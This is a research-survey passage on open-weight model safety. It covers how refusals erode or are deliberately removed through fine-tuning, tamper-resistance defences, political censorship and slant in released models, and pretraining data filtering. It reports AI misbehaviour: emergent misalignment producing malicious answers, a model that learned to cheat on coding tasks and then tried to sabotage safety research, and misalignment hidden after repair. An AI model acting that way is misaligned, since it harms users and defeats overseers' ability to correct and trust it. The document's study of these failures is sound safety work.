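Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied small artificial models whose abilities they knew exactly. One model could count how often a certain letter appeared in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some of the training data, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the model could find the new answer by counting the old letter and adding a constant. They call this kind of small addition a "wrapper". They found that fine-tuning rarely changed the underlying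 ability, which came back after a little more training. They saw the same pattern in a language model trained on simple stories, and warned that people could accidentally remove a safety wrapper while fine-tuning for something unrelated.

Much of the effect of refusal training could come from changing the first few words of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two chat models. Llama 2 7B Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. When the researchers made the base versions, which had no refusal training, start their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had already learned to follow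 an apology with a refusal, because that is a normal pattern in written text.

Qi and colleagues also compared the trained and base models token by token on harmful answers. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. They suggest that supervised training contains almost no examples of answers that start out harmful and then turn into a refusal, because people who write demonstrations don't naturally write them. They also suggest that in reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the reward can rarely correct what would follow one.

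Later work partly supports this account. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites evidence that refusals depend on a small fraction of a model's neurons, and a theoretical argument that further training pulls models back towards their pretraining behaviour. But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, points out that such studies cover selected models and settings, and do not establish that training after pretraining affects only style.

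Training can also produce deeper refusals. Qi and colleagues did this by adding examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of DPO that made unsafe text less likely throughout the answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its average effect was about 2.7 times that of standard DPO. Nguyen and colleagues found that training with reasoning also changed how refusals work internally. In Llama and Qwen, the signal separating harmful from harmless requests built up gradually through the network, while the other two methods produced a peak in the middle. However, deeper refusals do not necessarily survive changes to the weights.

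### Accidental erosion

A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model for customer service or coding may remove its refusals, usually without meaning to.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two chat models on just 100 harmless examples. The share of harmful test requests that the models answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5 7B. General ability, measured by a broad knowledge test, fell much less, from 68.6 to 55.0 for Llama and from 74.3 to 69.7 for Qwen.

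Giving the models extra refusal training first helped little. A version of Llama trained on about 10,000 additional safety examples answered none of the harmful requests before the harmless fine-tuning and 59.6% of them after it. The Llama models also still answered more than half of the harmful requests when the researchers picked the harmless examples that should interfere least with safety according to two existing measures.

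A lighter form of fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, did less damage at first. Llama answered 2.4% of harmful requests after training on 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000, so this method mainly delays the damage.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of the problem. It covers 138 versions of eight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on harmless data. Refusals weakened in 84 of them, meaning that the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. In the main group of 105 versions, refusals weakened in 54 of the 63 trained on general instructions or coding requests, but in only 3 of the 42 trained on maths problems or medical exam questions. A company therefore can't assume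 that its own fine-tuning is safe because someone else's was.

Cao and colleagues also looked for the cause of the weaker refusals. The fine-tuned models might no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or they might still do so but with less effect on their answers. To test these explanations, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

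At the end of the user's request, the probe scored a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one more than 99.8% of the time in all 138 versions, even those that went on to answer most harmful requests. Slightly later, at the last token before the answer begins, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% in the other versions.

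This fits the wrapper idea well, but a probe shows only that information is present in the model, not that the model uses it. The near-perfect scores are also partly due to the test set, because its harmful and harmless requests came from different sources. On requests from other sources, the probe was weaker even in the original models, and the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation between harmful and harmless requests, measured at the end of the request.

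Guo and colleagues provide more direct causal evidence. They copied the internal activity of the final layer from an original Llama model into the weakened version, at the point where the answer starts. This restored about 97% of the original advantage of refusing words over complying ones. The weakened model still had a signal for refusal, but its signal for compliance had become stronger.

Repairing accidental erosion therefore takes few safety examples. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, 10 were enough to bring harmful answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. A downstream developer can repeat the original refusal tests after each round of fine-tuning and add safety examples if the results are worse. A probe made from the original model could also help an operator spot harmful requests after fine-tuning, if its accuracy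 holds up on real traffic.

The effect of fine-tuning on the largest models is less clear. Neither study tested a model above 32 billion parameters, and Cao and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. The studies therefore don't cover a case like Cursor's Composer 2, which was built from the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 partly by reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning can also shift a model's wider values, and a refusal test alone would not reveal that.

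### Deliberate removal and hardened training

Someone who wants the refusals gone won't repair them, and can keep trying different changes until one works. A safeguard against deliberate removal therefore has to survive the most effective modification available, whereas ordinary fine-tuning is enough of a test for a safeguard against accidents.

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added protection, and found that every one could be changed to comply with harmful requests while keeping most of its general ability. All 21 had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

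Some defences work during fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards, but only someone who controls that process can apply them. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can do so, whereas the developer of a downloadable model has to build in any protection before release. Researchers have tried several ways of building it in, which can be called hardened training. Hossain and colleagues measured general ability with a difficult multiple-choice test and scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests.

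One approach, used by a method called TAR, is to simulate modification during training. The developer makes a temporary copy of the model, changes it as a later user might, and measures how well the refusals survive. The algorithm then adjusts the original weights so that refusals would survive better, while another part of the training tries to preserve ordinary abilities. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, TAR reduced the worst harmfulness score after modification from 0.88 to 0.76, but the model's general score fell from about 0.45 to 0.18 before anyone had modified it. About 0.08 of that loss came from not giving answers in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it helped slightly on one and had no effect on the other two.

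Another approach changes the internal activity that harmful content produces. During training, the developer pushes this activity away from its usual pattern, so that it no longer leads to a useful harmful answer, and keeps the activity for ordinary content close to the original. The general test score was about 0.45 with and without the version called CRL. CRL protected somewhat against accidental damage, lowering the average harmfulness score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. It did not lower the average after deliberate modification, which was 0.85 with or without it.

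Developers can also disturb a model's internal activity while it processes training examples, and train it to refuse despite the disturbance. They hope its refusals will then withstand the similar shifts that later fine-tuning causes. In a test of one such method, T-Vaccine, the general scores of the two Llama models fell from between 0.38 and 0.46 to below 0.1, which is no better than guessing. The average harmfulness score after deliberate modification was still at least 0.70.

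These results come from the settings that each method's developers recommended, and better settings can reduce the drop in a model's general score. With tuning, Booster, which dampens the effect of harmful training steps, lowered the general score of Llama 3 8B Instruct by 8 points instead of 14. Tuned defences also helped against a much weaker form of modification. Booster reduced the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3 8B. Neither of the two defences tested this way withstood the full-strength modification. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper that supports investment in this kind of protection, calls it "early-stage and technically demanding".

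### Claimed and tested resistance

Casper and colleagues write that developers of defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. The best result they know of from tests by other researchers is resistance to only several hundred steps, where a step is one update of the weights. They put the figure at dozens of steps for ordinary refusal training and for methods meant to make a model forget.

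The gap may be smaller than it sounds because one step usually uses several examples. If each step used ten, 300 steps would cover 3,000 examples. Hossain and colleagues, citing the same review, give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger. A fair comparison would need the number of steps, the number of examples and the computing used in each test.

Still, there are good reasons to trust the independent tests more. Developers choose which modifications to test their defences against, and a defence can overfit to those and withstand little else. Hossain and colleagues found that the original papers on four well-known defences didn't use a standard set of tests. Casper and colleagues add that defences that survive repeated fine-tuning tend to greatly reduce the model's knowledge and fluency.

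### Does partial resistance help?

Enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so Casper and colleagues think the realistic aim is to make removal hard enough that fewer people manage it. On this view, a defence that fails after several hundred fine-tuning steps may still be worthwhile, because some people would lack the skill, computing power or patience to get that far.

The same researchers doubt that current methods create a meaningful barrier. They estimate that removing a model's safeguards might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, even if the model resisted thousands of training steps. A tenfold increase would still leave the cost in the hundreds. They think training data could be a bigger obstacle than computing if suitable data were hard to obtain, but nobody has shown how much this slows people down. Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining has made resistance last longer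 on some subjects.

Raising the cost of modifying a model mainly affects the first person to do it, because once that person publishes the altered model, everyone else only has to download it. That would change if hosting platforms got much better at finding and removing altered copies.

To provide better evidence, independent teams could first try to remove the safeguards from a hardened model and from an otherwise identical ordinary one. They would need to choose their own methods and report the time, money, data and expertise each attempt took, as well as how much general ability the altered model kept. A large and consistent difference would show that the defence makes safeguards harder to remove, but not that it reduces misuse. To study misuse, researchers could release comparable models with and without the defence and track how soon altered copies appear and how many people download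 them.

A defence against accidental erosion of refusals can meet a lower standard, because it only has to survive the fine-tuning that ordinary companies do. Those companies want to keep the refusals, so even the modest improvement from CRL would be useful to them.

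## How do the values of released models deviate from what was intended?

A model can pass every refusal test and still give answers that its developer or its users did not want. It may repeat a government's account of a disputed event, or avoid a subject without openly refusing. These deviations have three main sources. A model can acquire values from its training data, including data generated by another model. Its developer can deliberately train in values that later users don't share. Fine-tuning by others can also change the model's values, often by accident.

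### Measuring the gap

Suppose a developer wants a model to reflect opinion in a country where 40% of people agree with a statement, 40% are neutral and 20% disagree. Over many attempts, the model agrees 70% of the time, is neutral 20% of the time and disagrees 10% of the time. One way to measure the gap is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

½ × (|0.7 − 0.4| + |0.2 − 0.4| + |0.1 − 0.2|) = ½ × 0.6 = 0.3

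A distance of 0 means the two sets of shares are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. Here, 30% of the model's answers would have to change to match the target.

The result depends heavily on how the tester collects the answers. If the software always picks the most probable answer, the same model answers "agree" every time and the distance doubles to 0.6. Averaging over languages can hide a deviation completely. A model that answers 80/10/10 in English and 0/70/30 in Chinese is 0.4 from the target in each language, but its average matches the 40/40/20 target exactly.

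Refusals cause a similar problem. If a model refuses half the time and its other answers match the reference split of 40/40/20, the distance is 0 when the tester drops the refusals and 0.5 when the tester counts them as a fourth answer.

Total variation also ignores the order of the answers, so a shift from "agree" to "neutral" counts as much as a shift from "agree" to "disagree". For ordered answers, a tester can instead add up the absolute differences between the cumulative shares. In the original example, this gives |0.7 − 0.4| + |0.9 − 0.8| = 0.4. With a target of 40/20/40, it would give 0.6, although total variation distance would still be 0.3.

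Most studies of political content have no target distribution. They measure how often a model refuses to answer, or how often its answers match a list of official positions. These rates are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how far any model deviates from what was intended.

### Values absorbed from data and from other models

Fortune (2026) describes a study in Nature that found Chinese state media in CulturaX, an open dataset for training language models. The study also found that several American models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, could reproduce distinctive phrases from this material at rates between 3% and nearly 10%. To test the effect, the researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 13B on additional state-coordinated media, after which it gave more positive answers about China's political institutions and leaders.

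The experiment shows that data alone can shift a model, without any instruction to favour a government. The phrases in the American models are weaker evidence, because a model can reproduce a slogan even if its other answers don't support it.

Gaps in the training data also affect a model's answers. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) notes that decades of censorship have removed some subjects almost entirely from the Chinese internet. A model trained on that text may give a wrong answer about a protest because it never learned about the event.

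A model can also acquire values through distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DeepSeek released six models distilled from R1, four built on Alibaba's Qwen and two on Meta's Llama. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in R1, ran 10,030 sensitive prompts on all six. In one example, a distilled model answered a sensitive question with a stock introduction of itself as DeepSeek-R1, which almost certainly came from the teacher. Other refusals are harder to trace because Qwen has political restrictions of its own.

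Inspecting a teacher model's outputs may not reveal what a student model trained on them will learn. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, an AI safety researcher, discusses cases in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to it. In the best-known experiment, a student came to favour owls after being trained on lists of numbers written by a teacher that favoured owls. The effect depends on the two models having the same or a very similar starting point, so it is a greater concern within a model family than between unrelated models.

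### Political content in Chinese open-weight models

Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and developers test for this. According to the China Media Project (2025), DeepSeek and Qwen models have been tested on Chinese political benchmarks, but Western models such as Llama have not. The developers therefore intended much of the behaviour described below, and it is a deviation only for users who want something else.

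The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, measures how often a model's answers match Chinese Communist Party talking points. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reports that three DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models did. The test had 190 political questions, according to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 matched the misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

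CAISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. In Chinese, it scored about the same as DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had expanded its question set since the first evaluation, so Kimi's 26% is not comparable with DeepSeek V3.1's 12%.

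CAISI has an institutional interest in the result. The US government's AI plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and its DeepSeek announcement quotes the commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But academic studies that used different methods also find large differences.

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating them in 100 separate conversations for most models. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models in that part of the test. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

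General technical weakness doesn't explain these results well, because the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. The tested version of ChatGLM, which had a low refusal rate, predated the Chinese rules of August 2023. That fits the idea that regulation increased refusals, but Pan and Xu caution that their study can't establish this, and that ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its low rate.

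Models from different countries differ in data, training and general caution, which makes comparisons between them hard to interpret. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, avoided much of this problem by comparing each model's responses to nearly identical requests. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government. The table gives the share of English requests that the models refused.

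| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American closed models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

For example, Kimi gave a practical plan when asked to help with a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

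The Chinese models also refused requests to mobilise people in support of a government more often (53.7%) than requests to criticise one (41.7%). This resembles earlier findings about Chinese social media, where censors often left criticism online but removed posts that could mobilise people.

In Chinese, the models deflected in 23% of their answers to political requests, for instance by recommending official channels, compared with 2% in English. The gap in open refusals between requests about China and requests about foreign countries was about 62 percentage points in English and about 20 in Chinese. Counting deflections as refusals widened the Chinese gap, but it remained smaller than the English gap. A test that counts only open refusals will therefore miss some of the censorship in Chinese, and a Chinese prompt may not always produce the most restrictive result.

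Most users will rarely notice these deviations. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found that Chinese models refused to answer financial questions in only 18 of 23,736 attempts, or 0.08%. But three DeepSeek models all refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. An analyst who covers Chinese state-owned companies would encounter refusals far more often than 0.08% of the time.

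The effects may extend beyond political answers. CEIAS, an institute that studies Asia, cites research by the security company CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. Adding politically sensitive context, such as saying the code was for use in Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe vulnerabilities by up to 50%, an effect that a refusal test would not detect.

### What remains after a download

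Refusals observed through an API may come from the developer's server rather than the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) sent 646 sensitive topics to R1 through DeepSeek's API and sometimes received only the error message "Content Exists Risk". This looks like a server-side filter, which would not affect someone running the weights themselves. Pan and Xu also used APIs, and Liu and colleagues say their experiments can't separate the model's behavior from the effects of its hosting.

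Other tests show that some restrictions are in the weights. CEIAS reports that *R1dacted* found censorship in R1 when it was run on local hardware. Yu's 2024 comparison, *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, put the same questions to models on Hugging Face and on their Chinese platforms. DeepSeek's answers were pro-government on both. Qwen's and Baichuan's answers sometimes varied, and were more liberal on Hugging Face and in English.

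Later releases are not necessarily freer. The China Media Project cites data from SpeechMap.ai, a non-profit that tracks model answers, showing that R1-0528 was the most tightly controlled DeepSeek version as of June 2025. It often answered sensitive questions with standard government wording.

A company that builds on such a model may pass the restrictions on to its own customers. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) counted 19 open models that Japanese companies had built on Qwen or DeepSeek. They tested four of the Qwen-based ones, along with 17 Chinese models and four Llama models. They asked each model, in Chinese, 300 questions from a Chinese compliance test about state power, national security and national unity. They then searched the answers for phrases that signal a refusal or a reservation, such as "I cannot answer" or "As an AI language model".

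The Chinese models refused or expressed reservations 40.7% of the time on average, compared with 11.7% for the Japanese models and 5.8% for the Llama models. Among the four Japanese models, the rate was 0% for two, 11% for one and 35.7% for another. One of the Japanese models called Taiwan an inseparable part of China.

All four models had gone through continued pretraining on Japanese text, so that step alone doesn't explain why only two of them lost the restrictions. The study can't identify the cause, because the companies disclosed few details of how they trained the models.

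These refusal rates can overstate or understate a model's political alignment. Several of the 300 questions ask for help with spreading false information, which a model with ordinary safety training might also refuse. Llama 2 13B refused 21.3% of the full set, even though Meta had no reason to enforce Chinese rules. Keyword counts can be too low, because an answer that confidently repeats an official position contains no refusal phrase. Ito and Takaguchi also read individual answers and confirmed that two of the derived models had lost much of their political character.

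Because the questions were in Chinese, the study also doesn't show how often a Japanese user would encounter these answers. CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking suggest it could be much less often than a Chinese-language user would. A company building on a Chinese model would be safest testing both the base model and the finished product in Chinese and in every language its customers use.

### Slant in American and European models

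There is less evidence about political slant in American and European open models, partly because many tests aren't designed to find it. Testing with CAISI's list of Communist Party talking points can show that an American model rarely repeats them, but not whether it favours American positions. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) study political bias on both American and Chinese issues and write that there is little evidence on how such biases vary across languages.

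The experiment by Liu and colleagues partly tests this, because its foreign-democracy settings included American cities such as Washington and Atlanta. The American models refused none of the requests in those settings, so they showed no sign of protecting their own government from political activity. They refused 22.9% of the same requests when the setting was China. This might be because of the risks to protesters there, but the experiment can't establish the reason. The American models in this comparison were all closed, and the results for Llama 3.1 8B are combined with those for a Qwen model.

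The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, found in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) that models were more likely to support governments that permit criticism, but also more likely to say that people should not protest against governments that restrict it. Refusal rates for these opinions did not differ significantly between the two groups of governments. A model can therefore express a preference for freer governments while discouraging protest where it is most restricted, and counting refusals would not detect this.

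By Chinese standards, Western models deviate in the other direction. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) tested models with 2,303 questions and found that Chinese models complied more in every category, though the difference was smaller on commercial law. The low-scoring group included an older model from France's Mistral, but also the Chinese model Yi 34B. The researchers suggest that both came out too early to reflect the detailed Chinese standards of 2024. Yi also gave answers with a liberal and market-friendly slant in Yu's test, so a developer's nationality is a poor substitute for testing the model.

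### Values that change during later fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not disclose them to the user. The model then began giving malicious answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. Kwon quotes one of these answers in *Emergent Misalignment*, a summary of the work: "Humans should be enslaved by AI."

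This effect, called emergent misalignment, appeared in several models and was strongest in GPT-4o and an open-weight Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters. It disappeared in a control experiment that kept the same code but had the user in the training examples ask for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model apparently learned from the deception as well as from the faulty code.

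Emergent misalignment differs from the accidental loss of refusals that Guo and colleagues found after harmless fine-tuning. A model without refusals gives harmful help when someone asks for it, while an emergently misaligned one may offer it to a user who asked for something else. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by using a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse. Before further training, this model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, and only in a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on incorrect answers, it became about as broadly misaligned as the safety-trained model did. Refusal training therefore didn't cause the effect or give much protection against it.

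Reinforcement learning can also produce misalignment. Evans describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then became misaligned more widely. When the researchers used the model on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work.

A model can learn to behave badly everywhere even when its training data covers only one subject. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) compared this general misalignment with misalignment confined to the training subject. To produce the narrow kind, the researchers had to add a penalty that limits how far the model's output probabilities move from the original model's. Without the penalty, the model learned general misalignment, which fitted the data better and was less sensitive to small disturbances. The paper also identified an internal representation of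 general misalignment that developers could monitor.

Additional training can correct a model's visible behaviour without removing the underlying change. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Its rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions fell to 0.1%. But when given a coding instruction similar to the original training data, the model still showed substantial misalignment on two of the eight questions. A company that downloads a repaired model usually can't see its training history, so it may not know which situations to test.

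Screening the training data catches only some of these problems. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) included one-sided summaries that left out important caveats, and manual review found some that a strict version of the automated check had missed. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) describe a stress test at Anthropic in which an AI model eventually produced training data that passed a safety screen but still made a small research model misaligned.

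*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke and colleagues, November 2026) reports a related problem in small models. Harmful data that did little by itself could create a hidden behaviour once clean data was added, so a low share of bad examples does not prove that a dataset is safe. Downstream developers also need to compare the model before and after fine-tuning, on general questions and on prompts that resemble the new training data.

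### A common scale and its limits

Models deviate in many ways, so a standard test would make them easier to compare. *Seeking Human Security Consensus* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes one based on 1,126 real incidents involving generative AI. Four researchers labelled the value problem in each incident and grouped the resulting 31 concepts into 12 categories. The categories fall into three layers: basic human safety, widely shared expectations such as fairness and reliability, and values that vary with culture and politics.

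The team wrote 266 test cases and used the 90 text cases to test six models. GPT-5.2 scored each answer from 0 to 10. Claude Opus 4 averaged 9.25 and GPT-5.1 averaged 9.20. The open-weight models did worse, with Qwen3 averaging 7.85 and DeepSeek-V3 averaging 5.58. Models generally did best on basic safety, averaging 8.10, compared with 7.42 on shared expectations and 7.62 on culturally variable values.

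Categories based on incidents have an advantage over those based on abstract principles because they reflect harm that someone reported. But incident databases and news reports record scandals better than subtle slant, so a model that consistently leaves out one side of a dispute may never appear in them.

The scores also depend on the judge, GPT-5.2. Human reviewers checked 648 of the 1,620 scores and revised only 17, which suggests that GPT-5.2 applied the written criteria consistently. But the reviewers were checking existing scores and might have chosen different ones independently. GPT-5.2 also comes from the same company as one of the two top models. A better test would add a second judge from another developer and human scores assigned blind.

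Questionnaires are also unreliable when a model's answers change between chats or languages. Yu asked four Chinese models to agree or disagree with seven political statements, and Qwen and Baichuan sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question in a new chat. Baichuan agreed in English that rich people are entitled to better medical care if they pay for it, but disagreed in Chinese. A single answer from such a model is close to meaningless, and an average may describe an opinion the model rarely expresses.

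Even stable questionnaire answers may not predict what a model does. Liu and colleagues asked the four Chinese models to classify political requests instead of helping with them. In 95.2% of cases, the three that never refused this task correctly recognised criticism that didn't involve organising. Yet the Chinese models had refused many such requests when asked to help. A questionnaire would have shown that they could make the distinction, but not that they failed to act on it. Realistic tasks, tested in matched pairs that differ in one detail, are better evidence of how a model will treat its users.

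### Whose intention counts?

All these measurements need a target, and people disagree about what it should be. One objection is therefore that "value deviation" is just a technical name for a political disagreement. For example, a Chinese regulator may consider Kimi's refusal to help with a petition in Beijing correct, while a Canadian company using the model may consider it a serious defect.

Developers can publish their targets for a model's values, as Bai and colleagues did with the principles used to train their assistant, so that outsiders can check the model against them. According to Fortune, Anthropic reports that Claude scored 94% on the company's own test of political even-handedness. Such a score is useful only if others can examine the questions and repeat the test. A published target can also be vague or objectionable, so meeting it doesn't show that the model's values are good.

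Another reply is to accept several targets. The layers proposed by He and colleagues allow for this by keeping basic safety fixed and letting political and cultural values vary. But someone still has to decide which layer a question belongs to. For example, organising a peaceful protest is a basic right in one country and a question of public order in another. The benchmark also gives each model a single score on the culturally variable layer, although the right answers in that layer are supposed to depend on context.

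The narrowest definition of value deviation counts only departures from what the developer declared. It works well for emergent misalignment, which no ordinary developer intends, and gives a clear result when a model fails its specification. But it misses political censorship that the developer has declared. It also exempts developers that declare nothing, as is common with early-stage releases.

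When many parties will adapt a model, it makes more sense to report its deviation from several targets and name each one. The model that answered 70/20/10 is 0.3 from a population that answers 40/40/20, but only 0.1 from one that answers 70/10/20. A downstream company can choose the target that fits its users, while the developer's declared target remains the fairest standard for judging whether the developer's training worked.

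## Can harmful knowledge be kept out of a model during training?

Fine-tuning can quickly remove a model's refusal to discuss a dangerous subject because the knowledge is still in its weights. If the model never learned the subject, someone who wants that ability has to teach it, which takes suitable training material as well as computing power. In pretraining data filtering, the developer therefore removes chosen material from the training data before the main training run, to try to keep the model from learning it.

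### A keyword list followed by a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters, when other open studies of filtering used models with fewer than 2 billion. They wanted to keep out knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. As a safer stand-in, they used the subjects covered by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test written by specialists on related areas of biology.

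Their filter has two stages. In the first, software searched all the training data for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 biology documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training set. In the second, a small classifier read the remaining documents and estimated whether each one really covered the unwanted subject. The team trained the classifier on 198,184 labelled documents, including ordinary biology texts that it should let through.

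The keyword stage flags 84,200 out of one million pretraining documents and passes the rest. The classifier therefore has to process only about a twelfth of the documents, which helps explain why the filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

A developer can drop all 84,200 flagged documents or only those the classifier also rejects, depending on how strict it wants to be. O'Brien and colleagues dropped all of them and used the classifier only in annealing, a shorter final stage of training on higher-quality text. The keyword list flagged 93,600 of every million annealing documents. One version of the filter dropped them all, and another dropped only the 49,600 that the classifier rejected. If the classifier rejected the same share of the flagged pretraining documents, it would drop about 44,600 and return 39,600 to the training set. The keyword list also includes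 a term as broad as "pathogen", so filtering with the list alone probably removes a lot of harmless text.

Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in pretraining and 50 billion in annealing. The filtered models were trained on some text more than once to make up for what the filter had removed.

Before testing the models, the team had to correct the WMDP-Bio test, because always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They removed questions that other language models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that second version. They also scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, though circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal activity on harmful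 content, lowered the score further.

Scores on reading comprehension, physical common sense and general knowledge outside biology were practically unchanged. The team acknowledges that removing so much text could still affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

### Teaching the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the subject removed from their training data. The models remained substantially resistant to learning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. This resistance was more than ten times that provided by the best defences added after pretraining.

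Fine-tuning the filtered models on harmless Wikipedia text also didn't raise their scores on the dangerous subjects, while the same training quickly undid circuit breaking. A downstream company is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident, although it can still weaken the model's refusals on everything else.

Having to run 10,000 training steps may not stop someone who wants the knowledge back, since extra steps cost little. O'Brien and colleagues consider the cost of suitable training material a more promising barrier. The WMDP tests and document collections cost over $200,000 to create, even though they are fairly harmless.

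The team also tried to strengthen the defence by teaching the filtered models false biology. A language model rewrote the biology documents with errors, and the team mixed the results into the annealing data. This barely slowed relearning and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The team suspects that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

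When a long, otherwise harmless text contains one unwanted passage, a document filter must either keep the passage or discard the whole text. A token-level filter can remove only the passage. For example, it could remove a remark about salmonella infections from an article about growing vegetables indoors.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this with medicine as the unwanted subject, because small models are too weak to show dangerous abilities. A classifier with 224 million parameters estimated how likely each token was to be medical. The researchers tried two ways of handling flagged tokens. In loss masking, the model still reads a flagged token but isn't trained to predict it. In removal, a placeholder also replaces the token, so the model never sees it.

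The experiments used models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. To match the largest model trained with token removal, an unfiltered model would need about one seven-thousandth of the computing used to train that model. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

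The largest token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology and about the same in other subjects. Their written answers were often nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

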